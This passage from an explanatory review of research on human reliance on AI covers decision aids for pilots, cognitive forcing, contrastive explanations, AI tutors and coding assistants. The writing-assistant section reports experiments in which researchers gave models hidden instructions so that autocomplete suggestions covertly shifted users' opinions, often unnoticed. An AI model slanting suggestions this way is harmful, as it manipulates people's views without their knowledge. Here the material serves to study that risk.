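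- Continuous support never recommended an airport. It highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red, and did so throughout the flight.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.
- The baseline showed the table without any AI.

The "AI" was a scoring formula the researchers had tuned by hand. It recommended Hanover and did not factor in traffic. The researchers told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

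| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations were significantly more likely than those without AI to overlook the traffic (p = 0.02). Two pilots in the recommendation group considered the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside and looked for their own options. This fits the idea that forward reasoning protected them, but two pilots are too few to establish it.

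The experiment doesn't show that continuous support is safer than recommendations. The same statistical test gives p = 0.30 for these two groups and p = 0.16 for recommendations against the combined version. With eight pilots in each group, only a very large difference could have been significant.

Half of the pilots with continuous support made the mistake even though their program never recommended Hanover, probably because it marked slightly wet runways in red at some other airports, including Berlin. Pilots judged the runways safe but found the red hard to ignore. The highlighting made Berlin look bad, which had nearly the same effect as recommending Hanover, so a decision aid isn't neutral just because it makes no recommendation.

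Pilots who had only recommendations were no faster than those with continuous support, although Zhang and colleagues had expected recommendations to save time. In one scenario, a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and the European mainland. Pilots with the combined version chose an airport 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.07). Many had already picked Casablanca for emergencies while the flight was calm, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots without a plan had to check the recommendation first.

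This advantage depended on preparing for the right emergency. In the Hamburg scenario, pilots had mostly prepared for a quick landing, but they had plenty of time and needed to land somewhere convenient for the passengers. Their plans were of little use, and the four groups took about equally long to decide.

Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Some pilots suggested the program should wait until the crew had made its own decision. One compared this to how captains should also wait, because a first officer who hears the captain's preferred airport first will probably just agree.

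### Making people think before they see the advice

Withholding advice until a person has decided is one kind of cognitive forcing, which is any measure that interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision and makes the person think. The term comes from medicine, where such measures include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative.

Many AI systems explain their recommendations so that users can spot faulty reasoning. But assessing every explanation takes effort, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people instead form a general impression of how competent the system is. An explanation can then increase their trust regardless of what it says.

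The researchers recruited 199 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates and tasted similar. One group worked without AI. Two groups saw a simulated AI's suggestions and explanations at once, and one of these also saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. The other three groups had forcing designs:

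- **Update:** participants decided first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.
- **On demand:** the advice appeared only if participants clicked a button.

The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the two designs that showed the advice immediately, but they didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, finding them harder to use and trusting them less.

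The benefit was also uneven, with people high in need for cognition (the motivation to do effortful thinking) gaining more than others. A design introduced to protect careless staff may therefore help them less than it helps their more careful colleagues.

Popularity matters because people can stop using a tool they dislike. The investors liked ExtendAI about as much as RecommendAI, even though it took twice as long. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that experienced people doing realistic tasks may be more willing to make an effort. But these investors had volunteered for a 90-minute study, and they might have been less patient in routine work with many decisions to make.

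### Contrastive explanations and a null result

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to make people think without delaying the advice. A contrastive explanation gives the AI's reasons for recommending one option over another, while an ordinary explanation gives reasons only for the recommended option. If the alternative is what the person would have chosen without the AI, the explanation can address her mistake directly.

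The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One of these people, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The program displayed a message that many people would choose resistance training for her but that the AI suggested pilates. The explanation was that resistance training may be better for building muscle, while pilates does more for flexibility.

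To find the likely human choice, the researchers trained a simple model on the answers of people who had worked without AI. The program then compared the two exercises:

$$\Delta = w \circ g(x, y_{\text{AI}}) - w \circ g(x, y_{\text{human}})$$

Here $g(x, y)$ is a list of scores for how well exercise $y$ suits person $x$ in intensity, goals and preferences. The weights $w$ come from an expert's judgements, and $\circ$ multiplies each score by its weight. Positive entries in $\Delta$ are reasons to prefer the AI's exercise, and negative ones are reasons to prefer the alternative. GPT-4 turned the result into sentences.

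The analysis covered 628 participants. Each answered five questions alone, then 14 in one of five conditions, then another five alone to measure what they had learned. The simulated AI gave the right answer to 10 of the 14 questions.

| Condition | Over-reliance | Score afterwards, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a predicted human choice | 58% | 47% |
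| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 41% |
| Decide first, then contrast with own choice | 59% | 43% |

Contrastive explanations with a predicted choice taught people more than ordinary explanations did (p = 0.02). The gain was eight percentage points, or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. The test came straight after the exercise, so it is unknown whether people would remember the lesson a month later.

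None of the contrastive designs significantly reduced over-reliance. This was most surprising for the people who decided first, because earlier studies had found that this order makes people less likely to follow wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the explanations were too persuasive because they told people why their own answers were worse than the AI's. GPT-4 wrote these arguments fluently even when the person was right and the AI was wrong.

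This explanation is plausible, and the physicians in the dermatology study who gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support the model may have had a similar experience. But in the exercise study, people who decided first read an ordinary explanation only when they had already chosen the same exercise as the AI, so it isn't clear whether the persuasive explanations cancelled the protection of deciding first or whether deciding first would have failed on this task anyway. The design also had the usual drawback of cognitive forcing without its usual benefit, since people in the decide-first group felt less competent and less free to choose than those who got the predicted contrast.

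People lost points mainly by rejecting the AI's right suggestions, not by over-relying on it. With AI support, they got about 56% of the answers right, far more than the roughly 30% people managed alone but less than the AI's 71%. When the AI was wrong, they got 14% right. It follows that they accepted about 73% of its right suggestions and 58% of its wrong ones, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. By the earlier formula for team accuracy, they lost about 19 points by rejecting right suggestions and won back about 4 by correcting wrong ones. They needed a better way to tell when the AI was wrong, because a design that simply made them more suspicious of it would probably have lowered their scores.

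### Evidence for and against the person's own ideas

Contrastive explanations still justify a recommendation. The AI researcher Tim Miller has argued for dropping the recommendation. His alternative is "hypothesis-driven decision support", which he also calls evaluative AI. As Koon (2025) summarises it in *A Beautiful Mind*, the AI provides evidence to "support or refute human judgements" and explains the trade-offs between options.

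The pilot on her way to Hamburg might be considering Hanover and Berlin. A program of this kind could show her that Hanover has good ground connections to Hamburg but will receive other diverted planes, and that Berlin is closer to her current position but has a slightly wet runway. She then weighs these points herself, along with things the program has no data on, such as her experience of landing at each airport.

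Miller argues that this would reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance and make better use of human expertise. The program gives no verdict to accept or reject wholesale, so the person can use one piece of evidence and dismiss another. She also sees the weaknesses of the option she favours. A fact-checking study cited by Buçinca and colleagues offers some support. People who saw reasons why a claim might be true alongside reasons why it might be false became less likely to follow a language model's wrong predictions.

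Other evidence is less favourable. Reicherts and colleagues describe an experiment that compared recommendations with a balanced list of evidence and with an AI that argued against the user's choice. Each had advantages and disadvantages, and none was best overall. However, the task was to classify short texts, and a balanced list of evidence may be more useful for complicated decisions.

Evaluative AI takes time and effort to use. A person who gets a recommendation has one option to check, while a person who compares the evidence for and against each of four options has eight lists to read. Buçinca and colleagues include evaluative AI among the methods that often take longer or feel less pleasant than a recommendation with an explanation. One study seems to have made it less unpleasant by letting users refine their hypotheses and watch how the evidence changed, so the interface may be partly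 responsible.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose such a program adds nine minutes to a decision, about the difference between the two investment assistants, and the user's time costs £60 an hour, so the delay costs £9. If the program lowers the chance of a £1,000 mistake by one percentage point, it saves £10 on average and is barely worthwhile. For a £100,000 mistake, the same reduction would save £1,000 on average. No study described here measured the reduction for an expert's real decisions, so a company would have to estimate it from its own cases.

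A program that only assesses the person's hypotheses also can't help with one she hasn't thought of. If the doctor suspects pneumonia but her patient has a blood clot in the lung, the program would assess only pneumonia. Reicherts and colleagues describe evaluative AI as helping people generate hypotheses as well as assess them, which would help here. But once the program adds "pulmonary embolism" to her list, it is making suggestions again, and she may be drawn to whatever it puts at the top.

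### Turning an explanation into a question

An AI that finds a flaw in an argument can also ask about it instead of pointing it out. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) calls this AI-framed questioning. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives an example from the study, in which someone argues that violent video games cause aggression, citing a player who stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. The AI asks whether one player's aggression means that anyone who plays such games will be aggressive, rather than stating that the argument generalises from a single case.

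According to MIT Media Lab, where the project was based, the researchers divided 210 participants into three groups. One got questions, one got the AI's recommendation with an ordinary explanation, and one got no feedback. The group that got questions was significantly better at recognising logically flawed statements than either of the others, and was also keener to check the information against other sources.

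The size of the effect is less certain. Business Digest reports that 70% of participants spotted the fallacy in the video-game argument when they got the question, compared with 50% otherwise. These figures come from a magazine's summary of one example, so they shouldn't be read as the average effect.

Catching more flawed arguments doesn't necessarily mean judging better. Suppose a person sees 50 flawed arguments and 50 sound ones. If an aid's questions help her catch ten more of the flawed ones, she makes ten more correct judgements. But if the questions only make her suspicious of everything, she may also reject ten more of the sound ones and gain nothing overall. A useful test would therefore have to report accuracy on both kinds of argument.

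The video-game question is also a leading one. Few people would answer "yes" when asked whether one violent player shows that anyone who plays will become violent. The AI has already classified the argument as flawed, and its question steers the person towards that conclusion. Question mode in idea generation differs because its questions aren't meant to lead to a particular answer. If people learn that the AI asks leading questions only about bad arguments, they could reject every argument that comes with one without thinking it through. They would then be over-relying on the AI even though it never told them what to conclude.

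Researchers have rarely tested decision aids that ask questions, and the newer experiments with investors and exercise advice used comments and explanations instead. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a design guide based partly on Danry's study, recommends the technique but warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire. It advises designers to test such attempts with the system's actual users. A test of questions should include cases where the AI has misjudged the argument. For example, the program might ask a leading question about a sound argument, and the researchers could count how many people abandon a correct answer.

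## Writing assistants: suggestions that move the writer's opinions

Autocomplete, the grey text that completes a sentence as someone types, is a form of suggestion mode, although it offers one continuation at a time and appears without being asked for. Someone typing an email may not think of this text as advice, whereas an investor who presses a button for recommendations knows she is getting it. Suggestions did little for the quality of ideas in the car experiment, but when people write about a public issue, suggestions can change what they think about it, possibly even if they reject every one.

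### Two assistants with opposite opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, first demonstrated that a writing assistant's suggestions can shift the writer's opinions. They asked 1,506 American adults to write at least five sentences in reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 participants to write alone, 508 to use an assistant that argued social media is good, and 491 to use one that argued it is bad. Both assistants used OpenAI's GPT-3. When a participant stopped typing for about a second and a half, a suggestion began to appear after the last word. The participant could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

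The researchers gave GPT-3 a hidden instruction specifying which view to explain, but when a participant argued strongly for the opposite view, the model's suggestions supported her view instead. The researchers therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended view.

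Another 500 people judged the finished posts sentence by sentence. Compared with people writing alone, participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, rather than doubling to 56%. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

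Haste explains part of the shift, which was 0.38 among participants who finished in under 160 seconds but still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

Participants then answered a survey. Jakesch and colleagues placed the main question some way after the writing task to make its purpose less obvious. Of those who had written alone, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant ($d$ = 0.22). The critical assistant moved answers in the other direction by a similar amount ($d$ = 0.19). The effect on attitudes was less than half the effect on the posts, so some participants had probably written things they didn't fully believe.

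Few people noticed the slant:

| | Model shared the writer's view | Model opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument | 34% | about 20% |

The split between the columns is approximate because the researchers asked participants about their original views only at the end, after the assistant had slightly shifted their answers.

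The concern with this result is that a hidden instruction determined which arguments the writer saw, and that she usually thought the selection was balanced. A writer who changes her mind because of a sound argument may be reasoning well. The result isn't over-reliance, because the question has no agreed answer for the model to get wrong.

### Autocomplete against a list of the same arguments

The people who wrote alone in the 2023 study saw none of the model's arguments, so the shift in opinion might have come simply from reading one side of the debate. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested this in a follow-up published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the follow-up's two experiments.

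In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another got autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing, without autocomplete. On a scale from 1 to 5, the autocomplete group's attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those of the group that wrote alone. Autocomplete also shifted attitudes more than the list did.

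Reading one side of the debate therefore doesn't account for the whole effect, and it is less clear what accounts for the rest. The autocomplete group may just have paid more attention to the arguments, because suggestions keep appearing while a writer is deciding what to write next, whereas someone can skim a list and forget it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism, but she offered several candidates. People may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, to avoid feeling inconsistent. They may infer what they think from what they have written, much as an observer would. Or they may find the model's side easier to recall when they take the survey.

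The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, to track how each person's views changed. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Participants with the assistant moved towards the position its suggestions favoured, while the views of those without it didn't change. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

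The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The study could have missed a small benefit, because the participants were split into at least four groups averaging fewer than 300 people each. But the researchers had expected a clear benefit, since similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

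The warnings may have failed because the writer learns from them which way the suggestions lean but not what they leave out. To correct for a slant against the death penalty, she would have to come up with the arguments for it herself while the assistant keeps suggesting more arguments against it. Warnings may work better in conversation, where the arguments plainly come from someone else. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that chatbots are less persuasive when people perceive them as politically biased.

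### What a count of accepted suggestions misses

The acceptance rate is a convenient measure of reliance because software can easily record how many suggestions a writer accepts. About one in four of the 2023 participants who had an assistant accepted no suggestions, so by that measure they didn't rely on it at all. In the standardised-testing experiment, the share was roughly 30%.

Dolan, Science News and Scientific American all report that participants who accepted no suggestions shifted too, but none gives a separate figure for them. Williams-Ceci's wording, that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, could describe an average over everyone. If the average shift was 0.45 points and the 30% who accepted nothing hadn't moved at all, the other 70% would have had to move by 0.64, which is possible. The claim is plausible, but a separate figure for this group is needed to confirm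 it. Comparing the group with everyone who wrote alone would probably underestimate its shift. The 2023 participants who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions, so people who accept none are likely to start out further from its position.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) show in *Reactive Writers* how a suggestion can influence writers even when they reject it. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant, replaying each session on screen as they talked. Participants said that when they paused to think, a suggested sentence was already there. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. "I'm reading the sentence." They then asked themselves whether they agreed with it, which is easier than working out what they thought about social media.

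Most writers accepted suggestions that didn't contradict their views, then added examples from their own lives. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but took up the critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected suggestions but wrote replies to them, so the suggestions still determined their subject. This influence doesn't always favour the model's position, since a writer who argues against a suggestion may become more convinced of her own view.

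Bhat and colleagues also analysed the topics in 1,291 of the sessions from 2023. Each suggestion a participant saw on a topic, such as loneliness or addiction, was associated with 4.43 more words about it in their post. Participants wrote 1.95 of those words themselves, so counting only accepted text would miss 44% of the increase. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic also raised the odds that participants would write something of their own about it by a factor of 1.65.

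These figures probably overstate the influence, because the model continued whatever the participant had typed, so someone already writing about loneliness would get more suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work isn't strictly causal. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more reliable. Participants with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than those who wrote alone, but that comparison covers the whole post, including any text they accepted from the assistant.

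The acceptance rate can also overstate reliance. If a writer has already decided to end her email with "I look forward to hearing from you" and presses the tab key to save typing, the software records seven accepted words even though the suggestion did not influence her. To measure influence, researchers need to know what people would have written or thought without the assistant. The 2023 experiment estimated this from a group that wrote alone, and the second follow-up experiment also used each person's earlier opinion.

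The same problem makes human authorship weak evidence of oversight. Suppose a council officer is writing a report on whether to close a street to cars, and her assistant keeps suggesting sentences about shops losing trade. She rejects them all, but they remind her of a bakery that lost customers after a similar closure, and she writes two paragraphs about it and never gets round to air quality. The log contains no accepted suggestions, and every sentence in the report is true and her own. A manager who checks it line by line will find no mistake, because the fault is the missing discussion of air quality.

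The officer would also say that she was in control, as the interviewees did. The interviewees could indeed delete or change anything, but they could judge only the suggestions they saw, and they did not choose which ones appeared. This resembles content steering in reverse, because the writer adopts the model's ideas and presents them as her own.

### Ordinary assistants and lasting effects

All of these experiments used assistants that researchers had deliberately slanted, and they measured attitudes shortly after a single session. Even so, the effects were modest. In the 2023 survey, the favourable assistant raised the share of people who called social media good by ten percentage points. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift was probably temporary. They chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, though the second follow-up found shifts on harder issues such as the death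 penalty.

An ordinary assistant would probably push writers toward one opinion less consistently. GPT-3 tended to follow a participant who argued strongly for one side until the researchers instructed it not to, so without those instructions it might have reinforced the participant's opinion instead of opposing it. But people use ordinary assistants every day, and no experiment described here tested whether small pushes add up.

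None of these studies tested how long a writing assistant's effect lasts, either. The nearest evidence comes from conversations in which a model openly tried to persuade people on political questions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an effect of 12.9 percentage points had fallen to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months. If the ten-point difference in the social media survey faded at the same rate, about four points would remain after one month and between one and two after 5 to 10 months. This is a guess, but opinions that people have put into their own words might last longer than ones they heard from a chatbot.

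The evidence is better on how ordinary assistants change what people appear to think. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom to rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph giving their views. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of these three inputs, with no instruction to favour a side. Participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Because this work is model-led, it provides little evidence about autocomplete, but it does test how reliably a person's final approval shows that a text reflects their opinion.

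Participants edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways, and in 63% of cases they preferred the model's version to their own. Other people, who didn't know which version they were reading, rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers 7.8 points more confident, when the model had helped. Most participants had said they wouldn't want an assistant to make their views seem more extreme.

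Some of the model's paragraphs may have been closer to what the writers believed. In about half of the cases where participants preferred the model's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own had, and a hesitant writer may hold a firmer view than she manages to express. Röttger and colleagues measured how writers came across to readers, not whether the writers' attitudes changed.

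In a second study with 669 writers, a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme also had no reliable effect on how often people edited the paragraph or preferred it. In a third, the researchers told the model to preserve the writer's position, but this didn't significantly reduce the distortion either.

Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea is his. This gives him a record to compare with the final text, but it may not be enough for people who don't make that comparison. Röttger's participants also wrote down their own thoughts first, and most of the time they still chose the model's version.

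## Tutors that give answers and tutors that give hints

Röttger's writers already knew how to write a paragraph, so they could have corrected the model's version. Students and trainees, however, often use a model while they are still learning the skill they would need to check its output. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes "never-skilling", in which a novice never becomes good, from "deskilling", in which an expert stops practising and gets worse.

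Either kind of loss can be hard to see while the person can still use the model. The quiz-taker in the earlier example corrected 5 of the model's 20 errors, and the team scored 77 out of 100. If a less skilled person corrects only 1 error but follows as many of the model's right answers, the team still scores 73.

Researchers have to test people without the model to measure their skill. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), experiments that do this have repeatedly found that people's assisted work improves while their unassisted ability stays flat or falls. The results vary a lot with the design of the interaction, and they don't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

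### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of GPT-4 in mathematics lessons at a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in autumn 2023. The main analysis leaves out the honours classes because the school hadn't assigned students to them at random. Their earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the trial in detail.

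Each class had four 90-minute sessions. The teacher first reviewed a topic on the board, then the students worked on practice problems, and finally they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems, and both parts counted towards the students' grades. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only during practice:

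- **No AI:** students had their textbook and course notes.
- **GPT Base:** students had a chat window like ChatGPT's. Its instructions were to tutor the student through the problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully.
- **GPT Tutor:** students had the same window, but the model had to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

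One problem was to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student typed "What is the answer?", GPT Base would usually give her the solution, while GPT Tutor would ask what she had done so far. If she hadn't started, its instructions were to ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she said the slope was 2, it would warn her she had misread the equation. Once she reached 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, it would confirm the answer and might ask her to explain it.

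GPT Tutor was human-led and close to question mode, except that its questions led towards one right answer. GPT Base was an open chat that students could have asked for hints, but they mostly used it in a model-led way. Their opening messages either repeated the problem or asked for the answer 67% of the time in the first session and 62% in the fourth.

The table adds the estimated effect of each version to the average of the students without AI.

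| | Practice score, with help | Exam score, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48%, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, compared with students who had no AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same.

The 17% drop is 5.4 percentage points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The simpler comparison the researchers registered in advance gives a drop of 3.5 points, or 11%. The harm is therefore well supported, but its size is less certain.

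Both versions also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but not in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores might have thought the weaker students were catching up.

### Why hints prevented the harm

GPT Base could have harmed students by teaching them incorrect mathematics when it made mistakes, or by giving them answers that let them skip the work. GPT Tutor avoided both problems because it had the correct solutions and withheld them from students.

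To find out which problem mattered more, Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base to solve each of the 57 practice problems ten times. It was right 51% of the time. If its mistakes had misled students, the students should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems it got wrong. Its reasoning errors had no detectable effect of this kind, and its arithmetic errors had at most a borderline one.

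During practice, however, students lost about as many marks to arithmetic slips as to mistakes in reasoning. They were probably copying, since they knew arithmetic fairly well and should have caught more of the slips if they had been following the solution.

Based on the published regression, GPT Base would have raised practice scores by about 36 percentage points on a problem that GPT-4 always solved correctly, as much as GPT Tutor did on average. GPT Tutor's large lead in practice therefore seems to come mainly from having correct solutions, and is weak evidence of how well hints teach. On the same kind of problem, GPT Base would still have lowered exam scores by an estimated 3.5 points, about two-thirds of the total harm. That estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the evidence suggests, but does not prove, that copying was the main cause. A version of GPT Base that had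 the correct solutions and could reveal them would have been a more direct test.

The hints did get students to take part. Students spent 13% more time with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base and sent it more messages per problem. By the fourth session, their most common first message to GPT Tutor was an attempted answer.

It is harder to explain why this extra work didn't raise exam scores. Students with GPT Tutor earned more than twice as many practice marks as those without AI, but given the margin of error, their exam scores are unlikely to have risen by more than about two percentage points.

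One possible reason is that GPT Tutor still did some of the work that students needed to practise. It could give the next step as a hint, and it told them whether an answer was right, so a student could have kept guessing until it accepted an answer. In the exam, students had to choose each step and check the result themselves.

The students without AI were also learning, from a teacher's worked examples, a textbook and their notes. Hints may look better when the alternative is no help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people working on mathematics problems, reports a learning gain of 17% with ChatGPT's help and about 2% with no help.

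The Turkish students misjudged their own learning. After each exam, those who had used GPT Base rated their learning and performance about as highly as students without AI did, although they had done worse. Those who had used GPT Tutor rated their exam performance higher than students without AI did, but their scores were no higher. This matters for oversight, because a student who wrongly believes that she understands parallel lines has no reason to practise more, or to doubt her own judgement when she checks a model's solution.

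### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who learn on the job. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could. Afterwards, without AI, everyone took a 14-question quiz on finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts behind Trio.

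According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points, though it states 17. The effect is fairly large by either figure ($d$ = 0.74, p = 0.01).

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Some participants lost time by spending up to 11 minutes on their messages to the assistant. But everyone with AI completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

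The gap in quiz scores was widest for questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise a model's code. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, while those with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin suggest that fixing errors was useful practice. That is plausible, but they hadn't planned the comparison between types of question, and they didn't vary the number of errors experimentally.

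The programmers seem to have judged their own learning more accurately than the Turkish students did. Programmers without AI reported learning more, and some of those with AI wrote that they had been "lazy" or that they wished they had paid more attention to how Trio works.

Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but only four had three years of coding experience or less. The results therefore apply more to experienced programmers who are learning a new tool than to beginners. The study also measured learning within about an hour, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio at work.

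### Asking for explanations or handing over the code

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned participants to work with or without the AI assistant, but those who had it chose how to use it. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the assistant write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
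| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The seven people who asked only about concepts kept the work human-led. They scored much higher than the four who handed everything over, and took two or three minutes longer. But the two people with the highest average let the model write the code and then questioned it until they understood. Two people is a very small sample, but their results suggest that people can learn from model-led work if they study it afterwards. Typing out the assistant's code by hand didn't help; people who did so scored about the same as those who pasted it in.

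These comparisons can't show that asking for explanations protects learning, and Anthropic's summary doesn't claim that it does. People using the three better patterns averaged 69% on the quiz, and those using the three worse ones averaged 33%, with 12 people in each group. The published effect size implies that quiz scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. If scores followed a bell curve, splitting the AI group into the 13 best and 13 worst scorers would give averages of about 67% and 33%. Grouping people by pattern therefore puts the averages about as far apart as sorting them by score would.

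That could happen if the way people used the assistant largely determined what they learned. It could also happen if people who found Trio easy asked better questions, while those who asked for one fix after another were already struggling. In that case, the 69% should be compared with the better half of the group without AI, which would have averaged about 83% by the same reasoning, rather than with that whole group's average of 67%.

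The Turkish trial gives stronger evidence that the kind of help matters, because it randomly determined which students got hints and which could get answers. Its data on what students typed have the same weakness as the programmers' six patterns, because students chose their own messages.

### Tutor, collaborator and solver

In *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes*, Khurana and Liew (2026) gave each of 48 participants three kinds of help in turn. The researchers are high-school students in Texas, and the participants came from one large public high school there. Participants used ChatGPT for short tasks in mathematics, writing and problem-solving, with two minutes for each question.

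In tutor mode, ChatGPT explained concepts and asked guiding questions but had to withhold the answer. In collaborator mode, it explained its approach and gave the answer. In solver mode, it gave the solution without explaining it. The researchers used a headband to record electrical activity in the brain (EEG) at the forehead, and scored how long participants waited before using ChatGPT, how often they paused and how many signs of stress they showed.

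Participants paused most in tutor mode and least in solver mode, where they were also quickest to turn to ChatGPT. They fidgeted, sighed and showed similar signs of stress most in tutor mode. This fits the car experiment, where question mode involved a higher workload than the model-led rewrite. The EEG readings did not differ significantly between the modes (p > 0.29 for every type of brain wave).

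The modes themselves partly explain the difference in pauses, because a person who gets a finished solution has little left to think about. The scoring was also coarse, since more than three seconds of thinking or writing before using ChatGPT counted as a clear attempt to work alone.

The EEG result doesn't show that participants thought equally hard in all three modes. The cheap headband recorded from only two places on the forehead, and movements such as writing can distort the signal. The participants were also an unusual group, all bilingual, with high grades and at least two years of daily AI use. Khurana and Liew describe the study as a pilot and acknowledge most of these limits. They also report no quiz scores, so the study can't show whether the extra pauses in tutor mode led to better answers or any learning.

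### Study modes that students can switch off

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic launched study modes for their products in 2025. In its summary, Anthropic says that ChatGPT's Study Mode and the Learning and Explanatory modes of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, are meant to foster understanding. Bastani's trial predates these modes, and Shen and Tamkin used an ordinary coding assistant.

GPT Tutor's results only partly indicate how general study modes will affect learning. Teachers had given GPT Tutor the solution and typical mistakes for every problem, whereas a general study mode has to handle whatever homework a student types in. Current models solve school mathematics far more reliably than GPT-4 did in 2023, which makes up for part of this difference but also lets students who want to copy get correct answers from an ordinary chatbot almost every time.

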